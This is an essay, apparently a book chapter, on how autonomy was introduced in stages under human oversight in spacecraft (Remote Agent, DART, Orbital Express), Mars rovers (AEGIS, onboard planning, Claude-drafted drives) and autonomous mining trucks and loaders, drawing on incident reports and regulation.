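The fault appeared after less than a day on the probe, although over 300 hours of system testing had not revealed it. It depended on tiny differences in timing, so another hundred hours on the same equipment might well have missed it too. A better way to look for it was with a model checker, a program that goes through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had used one on part of the executive and found five errors, one of which had exactly the same pattern as the later fault but was in a different part of the code. But building the simplified version had taken about 12 person-weeks, and NASA treated the analysis as a feasibility study, separate from the tests that qualified Remote Agent for flight. Because the software was an experiment, it also did not have to meet the testing standards for ordinary flight software.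 That was defensible because it could be switched off, but the lower standard makes the flight a weaker precedent for software that a mission depends on.

The developers found the cause by Tuesday afternoon and quickly wrote a fix. Overnight they designed a six-hour trial to cover the remaining objectives and tested it together with the fix. The project accepted the new trial but rejected the fix because it had not been tested enough. The fault was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the developers had prepared a procedure in case it did.

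Flying software with a known fault followed a policy that the developers had already adopted. From January 1999, a board of senior developers had to approve every change to Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Any change could break something that had worked before, and the team had little time to check. On one of the most realistic testbeds, it managed only ten tests in four weeks. The board often preferred to leave a fault alone and plan the flight to avoid it.

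The six-hour trial ran on Friday 21 May. A message about the engine got lost on its way to Remote Agent, which then had a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but this did no harm and the experiment met 100% of its objectives. The objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a failure. Meeting them all was only weak evidence of reliability, since the software could do so despite getting stuck on its second day. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Ron Garret (2012), who had worked on Remote Agent, called it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" that had failed to pave the way for more autonomous missions.

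### A planner on Mars

Perseverance has used a more modest planner, called On Board Planner, since 5 October 2023. Before then, the ground team fixed the times of the rover's activities in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The new software adjusts the schedule to current conditions on Mars and to how long each activity actually takes, so the rover spends less time idle.

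The onboard planner averages 16 revisions a day, according to Chien (2026) in *Trusted AI on Mars*. By December 2025 it had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols and carried out over 12,000 activities. Scientists and engineers had requested all of these activities, so the planner mainly decides when to do them. JPL introduced it in stages and trained the operators along the way. It raised scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet...* (2026).

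### AEGIS

Software on Curiosity also chooses some of the rocks that the rover studies. The rover's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock up to seven metres away and determines the rock's composition from the flash. The laser hits a spot less than a millimetre wide, so it needs precise aiming. After a drive, the rover is among rocks that nobody on Earth has seen, and scientists usually can't pick one until they send the next day's commands.

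AEGIS fills that gap. Scientists describe the targets they want in advance, such as pale bedrock, by weighting properties like brightness, size and shape. The software takes a picture with the navigation camera, finds the outlines of possible targets, measures their properties and ranks them against the description. It then points ChemCam at the best match and starts the measurement without waiting for approval. In a second mode, people choose the target and AEGIS only corrects small aiming errors, which helps with features as narrow as a mineral vein.

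After a checkout on Mars, the team put AEGIS into routine use in May 2016 and used it 54 times by April 2017. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017) report in *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* that it picked the kind of material the scientists most wanted in over 93% of cases, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. The 24% is an estimate rather than the result of a parallel trial, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

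A wrong choice did little harm. The rover stayed where it was and touched nothing, and the laser left tiny pits in a less interesting rock. The scientists still got a usable measurement and could pick their own target the next day. Before the team could rely on AEGIS, it therefore only had to do better than firing blindly or leaving the laser idle for the afternoon, and 54 uses were plenty to show that. The same number of drives would be much weaker evidence for letting software cross deep sand, where one mistake can end a mission.

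### Two drives planned by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes drafted by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The rover got no new authority for these drives. Claude did work normally done by rover drivers on Earth, who study the images and set waypoints, the fixed places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions.

Claude worked from orbital images and slope data. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. JPL's engineers had first given it data and experience from years of driving. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised it. It also wrote the commands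 in the language JPL uses for its rovers.

The engineers reviewed the drafts and made only minor changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split the route there into shorter segments. The rover's own hazard avoidance is also poor at judging sand, so the drivers' review made up for a weakness in both Claude and the rover.

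NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that the drivers also set the start of the second drive's route themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. JPL's statement that Claude created the route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong.

Engineers then ran the commands through the simulation they use for every day's driving. They checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's software, to project the rover's position along the route and to predict hazards. Such a simulation is good at catching faulty commands, but presumably less good at predicting trouble from a patch of soft sand that is missing from its map.

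After the engineers sent the commands, the rover found its own way between the waypoints, but its software could choose paths only inside "keep-in zones". The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. JPL's animation of the second drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, shows the alternative paths that the software compared as the rover moved.

JPL delegated the drafting of the route and kept the review, the simulation and the rover's own safeguards. This is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, at which the computer suggests one option and a person decides. With these checks in place, a badly placed waypoint would probably have led to an edit, a detour or a drive that stopped early. The checks also make two successful drives weak evidence that the waypoints were good. Comparing how many corrections drivers make to each of Claude's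 routes and to each of a colleague's would be more informative.

The main benefit was saving work. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time, but the estimate comes from Anthropic's account, and two drives are little evidence for it. JPL had reason to want the help. Maimone and colleagues report that the rover's robotic operations team lost 25 people, or 53% of its members, between September 2024 and December 2025, and that budget cuts allowed JPL to replace only 40% of those who left. A smaller team gains more from a quick draft but has fewer people to notice problems such as the ripples beside a corridor.

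Ten months after the two drives, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described the rover as plotting its course between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth", so planners were apparently not routinely using AI to draft routes.

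## Spacecraft rendezvous: autonomy tried all at once and autonomy added in steps

A spacecraft approaching another in orbit cannot stop and wait for days when it is in trouble, as a Mars rover can, because the two craft will slowly drift together or apart if neither fires its thrusters. The approaching craft's fallback has to be a manoeuvre, which will work only if its software has correctly located the other craft.

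Two US missions gave software control of this kind of approach. NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) collided with its target in April 2005. Two years later, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA flew Orbital Express, whose two spacecraft separated and rejoined five times. DART attempted everything in a single flight that nobody could interrupt, while Orbital Express worked up to its hardest tasks over four months. The missions also differed in many other ways, so adding autonomy in steps may not be why their results differed.

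### DART's eleven hours

DART's target was MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART was to approach it, first to 3 kilometres and then to 1, and carry out a series of close manoeuvres, all within 24 hours. Its software mostly followed a timed sequence of fixed commands, whereas Remote Agent had made its own plans. DART could not receive commands from the ground, which NASA's overview calls "philosophically consistent" with a demonstration of autonomy.

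For eight hours DART met all its objectives, although operators noticed something odd about its navigation. It then began its approach and used far more propellant than they expected. They could see the mission would probably end early but could do nothing about it.

The cause was the software that kept track of DART's position and speed. Such software predicts where the craft should be, compares the prediction with a measurement, and corrects it by part of the difference. In simplified form,

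new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

For example, if the predicted distance is 100 metres and the measured distance is 110, a gain of 0.5 gives an estimate of 105 metres and a gain of 0.1 gives 101. A low gain reduces the effect of sensor noise but slows the correction of a bad prediction.

When predictions and measurements differed too much, DART's software reset and started again from the readings of its main GPS receiver. The receiver's speed measurement was off by about 0.6 metres per second, enough to shift the estimated position by more than 100 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. The software's gain, the weight it gave to new measurements, was too low for the estimates to recover, so the error grew until it triggered another reset, which loaded the wrong speed again. This happened about every three minutes throughout the mission, and DART kept firing its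 thrusters in response to the false data.

The same data led to the collision. DART carried a laser sensor, the Advanced Video Guidance Sensor (AVGS), which at first gave only the direction to MUBLCOM. The software would start using it to measure distance only after DART had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on, its information about MUBLCOM's direction became increasingly accurate while its information about distance remained very poor, so it steered straight at the satellite.

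DART's collision avoidance started 83 seconds before impact but relied on the same faulty data. When DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, its software estimated that it was 130 metres away and backing off at 0.3 metres per second. Nearly four minutes later, it wrongly calculated that its propellant had run out, when about 30% was left, and began its programmed departure. MUBLCOM survived without significant damage, but DART had met none of the 14 requirements for close operations.

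A command link might well have prevented the collision, but only if operators had acted on indirect signs, since they did not know about the impact even after it happened. The strange navigation and high propellant use would have been good reasons to hold DART a few kilometres away.

### How the faults got on board

DART's team had a fix for an error in the GPS receiver's speed measurements but never installed it. An earlier change to the reset procedure had made the software use these measurements, but most of the team did not know about the change. The people testing the receiver thought the measurements were unused, so they saw no reason to correct them. The simulator also treated the measurements as perfect.

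After most of the hardware tests, engineers found a unit conversion error in a simulation, and correcting it led them to lower the gain. Under pressure to launch on time, they did not test the new setting properly. After the accident, investigators used preflight test data to show that the original gain would have broken the cycle of resets.

Scott Croomes, the NASA engineer who led the investigation, told reporters that the mission "almost worked" (Malik 2006, *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says*). Removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the accident. But the software fell far short of its requirements, failing at about a third of the 2 metres per second speed error it was supposed to tolerate.

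The investigators also blamed the way NASA and its contractor, Orbital Sciences, had organised the project. The design team lacked experience with this kind of mission and rejected expert advice because it thought the advice was risky to follow. Croomes pointed out that the project was already paying these experts. NASA had bought only the data from the flight and left most design decisions to the contractor. NASA managers ruled that examining raw test data was "out-of-scope" for the agency's oversight team.

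This light oversight began when DART was a cheap, high-risk experiment with a proposed cost of $47 million. The final cost was $110 million, and by then DART had become NASA's first demonstration for its new plans to explore the Moon and Mars. NASA had become much less willing to accept a failure but had not changed how it managed the risks. The investigators wanted the government to set detailed specifications for such missions. NASA headquarters disagreed and argued that the existing kind of contract could work with proper peer review and rigorous management.

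### Orbital Express: seventeen approvals, then seven

Orbital Express tested whether one spacecraft could refuel and repair another. ASTRO, which Boeing built, had thrusters, a robotic arm and several kinds of sensor. NextSat weighed a fifth as much, had no thrusters, and served as both the spacecraft being serviced and the fuel depot. They launched joined together on 8 March 2007. The connection helped almost immediately, when a problem with ASTRO's momentum wheel left it dependent on NextSat's navigation system to keep its solar panels facing the Sun. SpaceNews suggests that the mission might otherwise have ended before controllers could send a software fix.

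The first tasks were to pump fuel and move a battery from one craft to the other while they were still joined. At this stage ASTRO needed several "approvals to proceed", which Boeing (2007) says the team used to monitor and evaluate the work closely. ASTRO carried out a programmed sequence up to a pause, controllers checked the data and could intervene, and the sequence continued once they approved. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, at which the machine waits if nobody answers.

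A complete fuel transfer had 17 of these pauses at the lowest level of autonomy and seven at the middle level, according to SpaceDaily's *Boeing Orbital Express Completes First Autonomous Free Flight And Capture*. The next transfers were to have none. The early transfers also gave the team information it could not get on the ground. *Leveraging Multiple Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve the Responsiveness in Operations Planning* (Knight, Chouinard and colleagues, 2014) explains that nobody knew exactly how long a transfer would take in orbit. If a transfer was likely to take 20 minutes but could take an hour, the planners set aside the hour. After several transfers, they could predict the time better.

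The date of each scenario depended on what the mission had achieved so far. Flight directors, mission managers, project management and DARPA all had input into the schedule, so the team seems to have judged its readiness as it went along, without fixed criteria.

Before the craft separated, ASTRO's arm moved NextSat through a range of positions in front of the sensors. Howard, Heaton and colleagues describe two scripts for this checkout in *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor*. One moved NextSat to the edges of the expected working range, and the other moved it beyond them to test how the sensors performed when they lost and found their target. Losing track of NextSat was harmless because the arm held it throughout.

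On 5 May, controllers ordered the first free flight. ASTRO backed away to 10 metres, held its position until communication conditions were right, then returned and captured NextSat within two minutes of the predicted time. It used about half its allotted propellant. Boeing rated the whole flight "Autonomy Level 4" in its log, which Cowing (2007) reproduces in *DARPA’s Orbital Express Encounters Serious Sensor Flight Computer Anomaly*. At that level, ground control "simply witnesses the operation", which is closer to level 7 than to level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's list.

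The team did not remove approvals evenly across the mission. ASTRO could already fly away from NextSat and return without approvals when fuel transfers still needed seven. DARPA had required this in advance, as Naasz, Zimpfer and colleagues explain in *Flight Dynamics and GN&C for Spacecraft Servicing Missions*. During free flight, ground controllers could only monitor and override ASTRO, and only while in contact with it. The free flights still increased in distance and difficulty step by step, but they had no approvals to remove.

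There was a practical case for treating the two tasks differently. Two joined spacecraft can wait for approval at little risk, but a spacecraft hovering 10 metres from another has to keep controlling its position while it waits. A ground station could contact ASTRO for only about five minutes at a time. Relay satellites offered nearly constant contact, but at a much lower data rate.

| Date in 2007 | What the spacecraft did | What people did |
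|---|---|---|
| From April | Transferred fuel and parts while joined | Approved steps, at first 17 per complete fuel transfer |
| 5 May | Separated to 10 m and rejoined | Ordered the start, then watched |
| 11 May | Separated to 30 m, aborted at 10 m on the return | Planned a way back |
| 16 June | ASTRO circled NextSat and rejoined it | Watched |
| 22 June | Met again from 4 km, with a capture by the arm | Watched |
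| 27–29 June | Met again from 7 km, then transferred fuel and a battery | Briefly helped to align the docking ports |
| July | Flew a rendezvous from over 400 km, then parted for good | Shut both craft down |

### The failed computer

During the second free flight, ASTRO had moved 30 metres away from NextSat and returned to 10 metres when the computer that processed its sensor data failed. ASTRO's fault-protection software immediately flew it to a point 120 metres from NextSat. DARPA's spokeswoman said this software put avoiding a collision "above all else" (Clark, 2007, *Computer problem interrupts satellite servicing demo*). As the ground team began to respond, ASTRO went into free drift, and the two craft coasted apart. They spent eight days 1 to 6 kilometres apart.

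Attempts to restart the computer failed, but a second computer, carried to show that the arm could replace parts, took over the sensor data. Controllers worked out a trajectory to bring ASTRO back towards NextSat. From there ASTRO flew the rendezvous and docked without input from the ground, as Clark (2007) reports in *In-space satellite servicing tests come to an end*. The main sensor for the approach was an AVGS like the one on DART. It found NextSat at 150 metres, although engineers had tested it on the ground only up to 100 metres.

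This was a brief and partial withdrawal of autonomy. People worked out how to bring ASTRO back from an unplanned distance, which it could not do itself, and left the final approach and docking to its software. The team then stopped for nearly a month to study the fault, and DARPA reviewed it before approving more free flights. Those flights still ran without step-by-step approvals.

The recovery had unintentionally tested ASTRO at distances the team had meant to reach later, so the planners counted some objectives as met and cut the number of rendezvous exercises from seven to five, then added a sixth at the end. *Orbital Express Program Summary* (Leinz, 2012) lists 15 fuel transfers and 8 transfers of parts, and says the mission met all 23 of its requirements and 25 of its 26 goals. Leinz worked for Boeing, but the count is specific enough to be credible. Naasz and colleagues slightly overstate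 the result when they say the mission did all this "without ground assistance", given the planned route back in May and the help with the docking ports in June.

### Whether the steps made the difference

Orbital Express cost $300 million, nearly three times as much as DART. ASTRO could measure NextSat's position in several ways because it had two visible-light cameras, an infrared camera and a laser rangefinder in addition to its AVGS. It also had a spare computer, and people on the ground could order it to abort. NASA published its findings on DART in 2006, in time for other teams to learn from them. With only one mission of each kind, nobody can separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of adding autonomy in steps.

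The two missions also faced different kinds of fault. ASTRO's computer stopped working, which its software could easily detect, whereas DART's receiver kept supplying plausible but wrong speeds. DART's engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if one kept working badly. ASTRO's successful abort is therefore little evidence that it would have detected a wrong speed. As a more direct remedy, NASA's investigators recommended giving future spacecraft collision sensors that are completely independent of their main navigation.

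The steps also contributed little to the recovery in May. More fuel transfers would not have prevented the processor failure, and ASTRO survived because of its abort software, its spare computer and the controllers. The team then had no choice but to attempt a rendezvous from several kilometres without the planned steps in between, and it succeeded.

Still, the steps had benefits. Starting with the spacecraft joined probably saved the mission in its first weeks, and the arm let the team test the sensors past their limits without risking a collision. The gaps between flights gave people time to study a fault before flying again.

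DART had no such gaps, although its flight plan divided the approach into stages. The plan included stops at set distances from MUBLCOM, where operators could have asked why the navigation looked wrong and what was using up the propellant. But the program was fixed and would have continued whatever they concluded. With a command link and a required approval at 1 kilometre, the same flight plan would have given them a chance to stop DART before it was close enough to hit anything.

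## Mining: driverless machines in areas closed to people

A mining company controls the ground its machines drive on. It can level the roads, survey every junction, put up radio masts and keep people out. DART's engineers could not change the orbit where it met MUBLCOM, and rover drivers cannot change the terrain on Mars. Much of the work of introducing driverless machines to mines has gone into preparing the site.

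By 2022, mines worldwide had installed 183 fleets of autonomous or partly autonomous machines, 44% of them in Australia, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick's *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023), a review funded by the US government's institute for occupational safety research. The most common machines were haul trucks in open pits and loaders underground. Loaders were driven by remote control before they became autonomous, while haul trucks mostly went straight from a driver in the cab to software.

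### Loaders underground

An underground loader scoops up blasted rock, carries it along a tunnel and tips it out at a dump point. The driver is in most danger at the rock pile, where the roof may have no support. Mines therefore gave drivers handheld radio controls so they could stand under a safer roof and steer the loader by eye. Cameras and better networks later let drivers work from control rooms, some in cities far from the mine. Then software took over the driving between the rock pile and the dump point. By 2006, De Beers was using partly automated loaders at its Finch diamond mine in South Africa, and more than 50 mines have installed such loaders since.

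Each trip usually combines teleoperation with supervised autonomy. The operator fills the bucket by remote control, then switches the loader to autonomous mode. The loader drives to the dump, empties the bucket and returns to the next loading point, which the operator has selected. The operator then takes over again.

Software took over the long drive well before it took over digging at the rock pile. Manufacturers were offering automatic bucket filling by 2023, but it was still far from standard. It probably came later because digging is harder to automate than driving in a tunnel. Tunnel walls stay in place between trips and can be measured with a laser scanner, while a rock pile changes shape with every scoop and its resistance depends on hidden boulders.

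Filling a bucket also depends on touch. At NorthParkes, an Australian mine, remote operators found it hard to tell when they had lowered the bucket far enough. If they pressed too hard, the front wheels lifted and spun. One operator judged the pressure by how much the camera picture shook. Engineers later added a sensor that changed the colour of the wheels on the screen when they slipped. Ferrell and Black had also found contact the hard part of remote work, although their operators were struggling with delay.

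Automating the filling would also have brought less benefit than automating the drive. A person in a control room is already safe from falling rock, and filling takes only part of each trip. If filling takes one minute of a six-minute trip, an operator who only fills buckets can serve three loaders and be busy half the time. At NorthParkes one person could control four loaders, but this was too tiring, and three proved best.

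On average, remote operators get less rock into each bucket than drivers on board. The loaders still move more in total because they can keep working through blasting and shift changes, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite an estimate of about 24% higher productivity. The two researchers found no reports of injuries from these loaders, which they attribute at least partly to keeping all people and other machines out of the area. This has sometimes failed in closed areas with several working faces, where automated machines started up while people were still at another face.

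Some mines gave up on automation, and NorthParkes succeeded only on its third attempt. Another mine, whose main tunnel was a spiral with tight turns, abandoned its project. The company had built its tunnels for drivers who were willing to work without a safety margin. Those drivers forced their loaders round the bends and sometimes hit the walls, but the automated loaders kept a reasonable margin and stopped whenever they got too close.

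### Trucks on the surface

Engineers began developing autonomous haul trucks for open pits in the mid-1990s, and the first commercial fleets started work in Chile and Australia in 2008. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu (2026) says it was first to market that year. Mines largely skipped teleoperation with these trucks. Software took over the driving, and a controller in a control room supervised the fleet. One controller described looking after 25 trucks on average, together with a "builder", who works on the digital map the trucks follow.

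The most plausible explanation for the missing remote-control stage is that it offered little benefit. A truck driver in an open pit is in less danger than a loader driver under bare rock, so there was less reason to pay for remote control. It would also have saved no labour, because each truck would still have needed a driver, whereas one controller can supervise dozens of self-driving trucks.

Mines did use remote control for bulldozers before giving them autonomy. They began on stockpiles, which can collapse and bury a driver. In a later Caterpillar system, the operator makes the first push in each strip of ground by remote control, and the dozer then repeats the push by itself. After at most 12 passes, it has to wait for the operator to reconnect. One person can supervise up to four dozers this way.

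Mining companies kept drivers in their excavators. Researchers had worked on automating excavators since the 1990s, but the companies judged the cost and risk greater than the benefit, and in 2023 Haight and Burgess-Limerick did not expect automated excavators soon. A driverless truck therefore usually pulls up beside an excavator with a person inside, while a second person cleans up around the excavator with a bulldozer and a third drives a water cart along the road to keep down the dust.

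### Inside an autonomous area

Underground mines can usually keep everyone out of the area where loaders are running. Open pits exclude only people and vehicles that the system cannot account for. Details differ between manufacturers, but a typical autonomous area in an open pit works as follows.

1. **Entry.** The mine marks the boundary and controls the entrances. A vehicle may enter if it carries equipment that reports its position, or if a vehicle with such equipment escorts it.
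2. **Routes.** The control system holds a digital map of the roads and of the places for loading and dumping. It assigns each truck a path, and drivers of other vehicles see the stretch ahead of the truck on a screen as a "permission line".
3. **Tracking.** The system draws a safety "bubble" around each staffed vehicle. If the bubble cuts across a truck's path, the truck brakes.
4. **Obstacle detection.** The truck's own sensors search for objects in its way, including ones that the system is not tracking.
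5. **Locking.** A person who needs part of the area can lock it on the map from a light vehicle, and the trucks stay out.
6. **Lost communication.** A truck that loses its connection stops. If the connection does not return, somebody has to go and drive it away by hand.

Each of these layers can fail, and people have to keep most of them up to date. At BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, trucks drove into areas that somebody had forgotten to lock, or had tried to lock without pressing the button properly. The trucks' sensors could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle, and trucks sometimes slid out of their lane when they braked for a suddenly detected object. Obstacle detection is also weaker in reverse, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard of trucks that had backed into things.

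Most mines that introduced driverless trucks kept them apart from trucks with drivers, but newer ones mix the two. At one mine with a complicated road network, running two separate fleets would have been too difficult, so the autonomous trucks treat trucks with drivers as if they were autonomous too. A new Australian coal mine uses driverless trucks for waste rock and human drivers for coal, and both use the same main roads. Its staff said the hardest part was training everyone on site to work safely around the driverless trucks. The regulator in New South Wales has warned mines against expanding their use of autonomous machines without assessing the new risks.

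### What Western Australia asks a mine to show

In 2015 the state's mining regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, published a code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*. Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining* reports that the code took 18 months to prepare. The working group included mine operators and equipment manufacturers as well as the regulator, so the companies helped write the rules for their own machines. The code is not law. A company may use another method that is at least as safe, but a court can use the code to judge what precautions were reasonable.

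The code treats the choice to automate as a commercial decision for the company. The regulator checks that the company can manage the risks. Even if communication with the machines is lost, the controls should keep safety "equivalent or better" compared with what could reasonably be expected at a mine with drivers. The code does not specify what number of trial hours or accident rate would show this.

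Before starting autonomous operation, a company must submit a project management plan. An existing mine must add to its existing plan, because autonomy is a substantial change under the code. The plan covers the system's limitations, the boundaries between autonomous and other areas, the layers of protection and how the machines reach a safe state when they fail. It also includes a detailed risk assessment, a training programme, a schedule for building up the operation and a method for investigating failures.

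During commissioning, a form of checkout, the company tests the machines in a separate area, following written procedures based on the manufacturer's recommendations. The tests cover the safety functions, the machines' performance and how the system's parts work together. The company should be able to trace each result to the version of the system it tested, so that nobody assumes an updated system passes because an earlier version did. The company also needs a formal process for handling remaining defects, evidence that its staff are competent, and approvals from the manufacturer, the regulator and others where required.

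After commissioning, the company should log every change to the control system, approve changes before installing them, test the machines again after upgrades and repairs, and regularly review whether they still perform as designed. Some incidents must be reported to the regulator, such as a truck moving without a command or failing to stop when told to, but a truck failing to start is not reportable. On withdrawing autonomy, the code suggests that restricted modes of operation may be appropriate after certain non-critical events, and inspectors can use it to support an order that prohibits an activity.

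An international standard, ISO 17757, covers much of the same ground for manufacturers and mines everywhere. The Western Australian working group contributed to the first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017). The second edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), is still current after a review in 2024. It does not apply to ordinary remote control. Among other things, it requires

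- a machine to stay safe if communication fails;
- a machine to detect when its sensors no longer meet the minimum requirements, and to inform its supervisor;
- a safeguard so that no single human error can switch a machine's mode unintentionally.

The standard leaves many exact thresholds, including the minimum for sensors, to a risk assessment. Compliance is therefore stronger evidence that somebody has worked through the hazards than that the system is safe at a particular mine. Regulators still find compliance useful, and the Canadian province of Alberta asks for a manufacturer's letter confirming it before approving an autonomous haulage system.

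Haight and Burgess-Limerick think both documents contain too little about people. The standard's list of hazards focuses on parts that fail, but accidents also happen when every part works as designed and somebody misunderstands what a machine is about to do. Several accidents in Western Australia support this criticism.

### Collisions in the pit

Between January 2010 and May 2021, the state's public database recorded 61 incidents with automated mining machines, 53 of them involving haul trucks. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a staffed vehicle got into the path of an autonomous truck. The trucks braked, but seven of these cases still ended in a collision.

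A driverless truck collided with a water cart at Jimblebar during a night shift in August 2014. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told the drivers about it. The driver of the water cart, which was coming the other way, had a screen that showed the truck's path but did not realise in time that the truck was about to turn. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and detected the cart too late to stop. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged.

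The truck had followed its instructions exactly. The regulator blamed both how the mine managed changes to its digital roads and the driver's incomplete awareness of the truck's path. The code of practice, published the next year, lists risks that mines should consider, including a junction that exists only in the control system.

The screens in staffed vehicles did not solve this problem and sometimes added to it. One driver misread a truck's position on the map and stopped three metres from it. Another was so absorbed in a screen mounted between the front seats that the vehicle came within about four metres of a truck. Drivers could also learn to rely on the trucks' brakes. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove across a junction less than 10 metres in front of an autonomous truck that had stopped for it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, though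 it might not have been able to on a wet road.

Rain caused the best-known collision between two driverless trucks, at Jimblebar on 16 March 2019. An empty truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to the regulator's account in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. The trucks were moving at 14 and 27 kilometres an hour, and nobody was near them. Canadian Mining Journal's *IRON ORE* reports that the mine resumed work within hours, but Mining Monthly's *BHP issued with improvement notice over Jimblebar crash* reports that BHP received an improvement notice. The trade site Mining Technology pointed out that the code's only guidance on heavy rain was a general remark about stopping work in "adverse weather".

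The autonomous trucks could not detect that a road was wet, whereas a human driver sees the rain, slows down and warns the others by radio. The trucks had traction controls, but otherwise depended on somebody to notice the rain and set a lower speed for that stretch on the map. Wet roads accounted for 27% of the incidents with autonomous trucks that Jimblebar recorded in the years around its conversion. Some of the water came from the mines' own water carts. On one ramp, a truck slid for several seconds because somebody had overwatered the road, and an engineering analysis found that the truck had worked as designed.

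A collision in New South Wales shows how weak a closed area can be if only a rule keeps people out. On 27 May 2019, a trainee under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers at the Wilpinjong coal mine when one reversed into an excavator with a person inside. The NSW Department of Planning, Industry and Environment investigated the accident in *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019). The procedure forbade staffed machines to enter a strip where a dozer was working, but no collision avoidance system was running. The excavator's driver, clearing loose rock along the cliff face, moved past the end of a protective bank of earth into the dozer's strip while the trainee was dealing with a fault on another dozer. The dozer pushed the excavator 1.5 metres sideways and kept driving towards its programmed position, hitting the excavator several times in about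 14 seconds before the dozer lost traction and its control system stopped it. The driver was unhurt.

### Stopped trucks that drove off

Stopping is usually a safe fallback for a Mars rover because nobody has to walk up to it, but in a mine somebody often has to approach a stopped machine. On 29 December 2019, two workers in Western Australia were about to board two stopped autonomous trucks when the trucks began to move. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the renamed state regulator, traces how this happened.

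A trailer that provided part of the wireless network had failed, and two trucks had stopped. Staff assumed the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume on their own, so two operators went to drive them away by hand. But the trucks were still connected and had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost communication. The system was holding the trucks back with safety bubbles around those vehicles.

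Staff were then told to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When the last disconnected vehicle was switched off in the system, its bubble disappeared and the trucks no longer had to wait. They resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab of one truck and took control. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks had been in "exception" mode, in which they may resume by themselves, rather than "suspended" mode, which makes them safe to approach. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not notice them. The trucks' sensors did not detect the people about to board. The regulator added that earlier network trouble may have made staff less alert to the danger, and that staff had been able to override functions meant to be critical safety controls.

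Removing the obstacle from the system was enough to restart these trucks, whereas Orbital Express needed a person's approval to continue after it paused during its early fuel transfers. Restarting without approval is convenient when a truck has stopped for a passing car, but dangerous when people take the stop as permission to climb aboard. A stopped machine is safe to approach only if it cannot restart until the person beside it agrees.

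The regulator told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also asked for better training, more robust networks and a risk assessment wherever staff may override safety controls. Finally, it suggested considering remote control for moving stopped trucks, although haul trucks had largely become autonomous without first being teleoperated.

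Other incidents happened during the change between automatic and manual control. In October 2018, a worker boarded an autonomous truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it into the path of a second one passing by. The first truck's tracking system had not fully restarted, so the second received no warning, and nothing in the cab showed the delay. In 2014, a "check driver" on board a truck to calibrate it seems to have switched it to manual mode by accident. Fifteen seconds later, the truck ran up the roadside bank. Taking back control can therefore be the riskiest part of an otherwise routine operation, and it deserves as much testing as the automatic driving.

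### Safety and productivity figures

The best safety figures come from companies that run the trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick summarise an analysis of BHP's records from Jimblebar, where incidents involving haul trucks, with or without drivers, fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between the financial years 2014 and 2018. The mine was converting to autonomous haulage during those years and finished in November 2017. BHP also reported 75% fewer collision incidents there than at its mines without autonomous trucks.

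Rio Tinto counted about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its surface mines with autonomous trucks and 2.76 at those with drivers.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the software. BHP introduced other safety technology in the same period, and Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are mostly in Australia, so they may differ from its other sites in their roads, training and management. Both companies also have an interest in showing that their investment worked. Independent checks are scarce. Haight and Burgess-Limerick could get detailed incident records only from Australia, and a search of 91,957 US incidents from 2010 to 2020 found none involving automated mining machines.

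Differences in reporting may make the autonomous trucks look worse in this comparison. The driver who crossed the junction in January 2018 told nobody, and the mine found out from the truck's recording. The same near miss between two staffed trucks might never have entered the figures. The difference is large enough to make it reasonable to believe that autonomous trucks have fewer collisions, even if "tenfold" is too precise.

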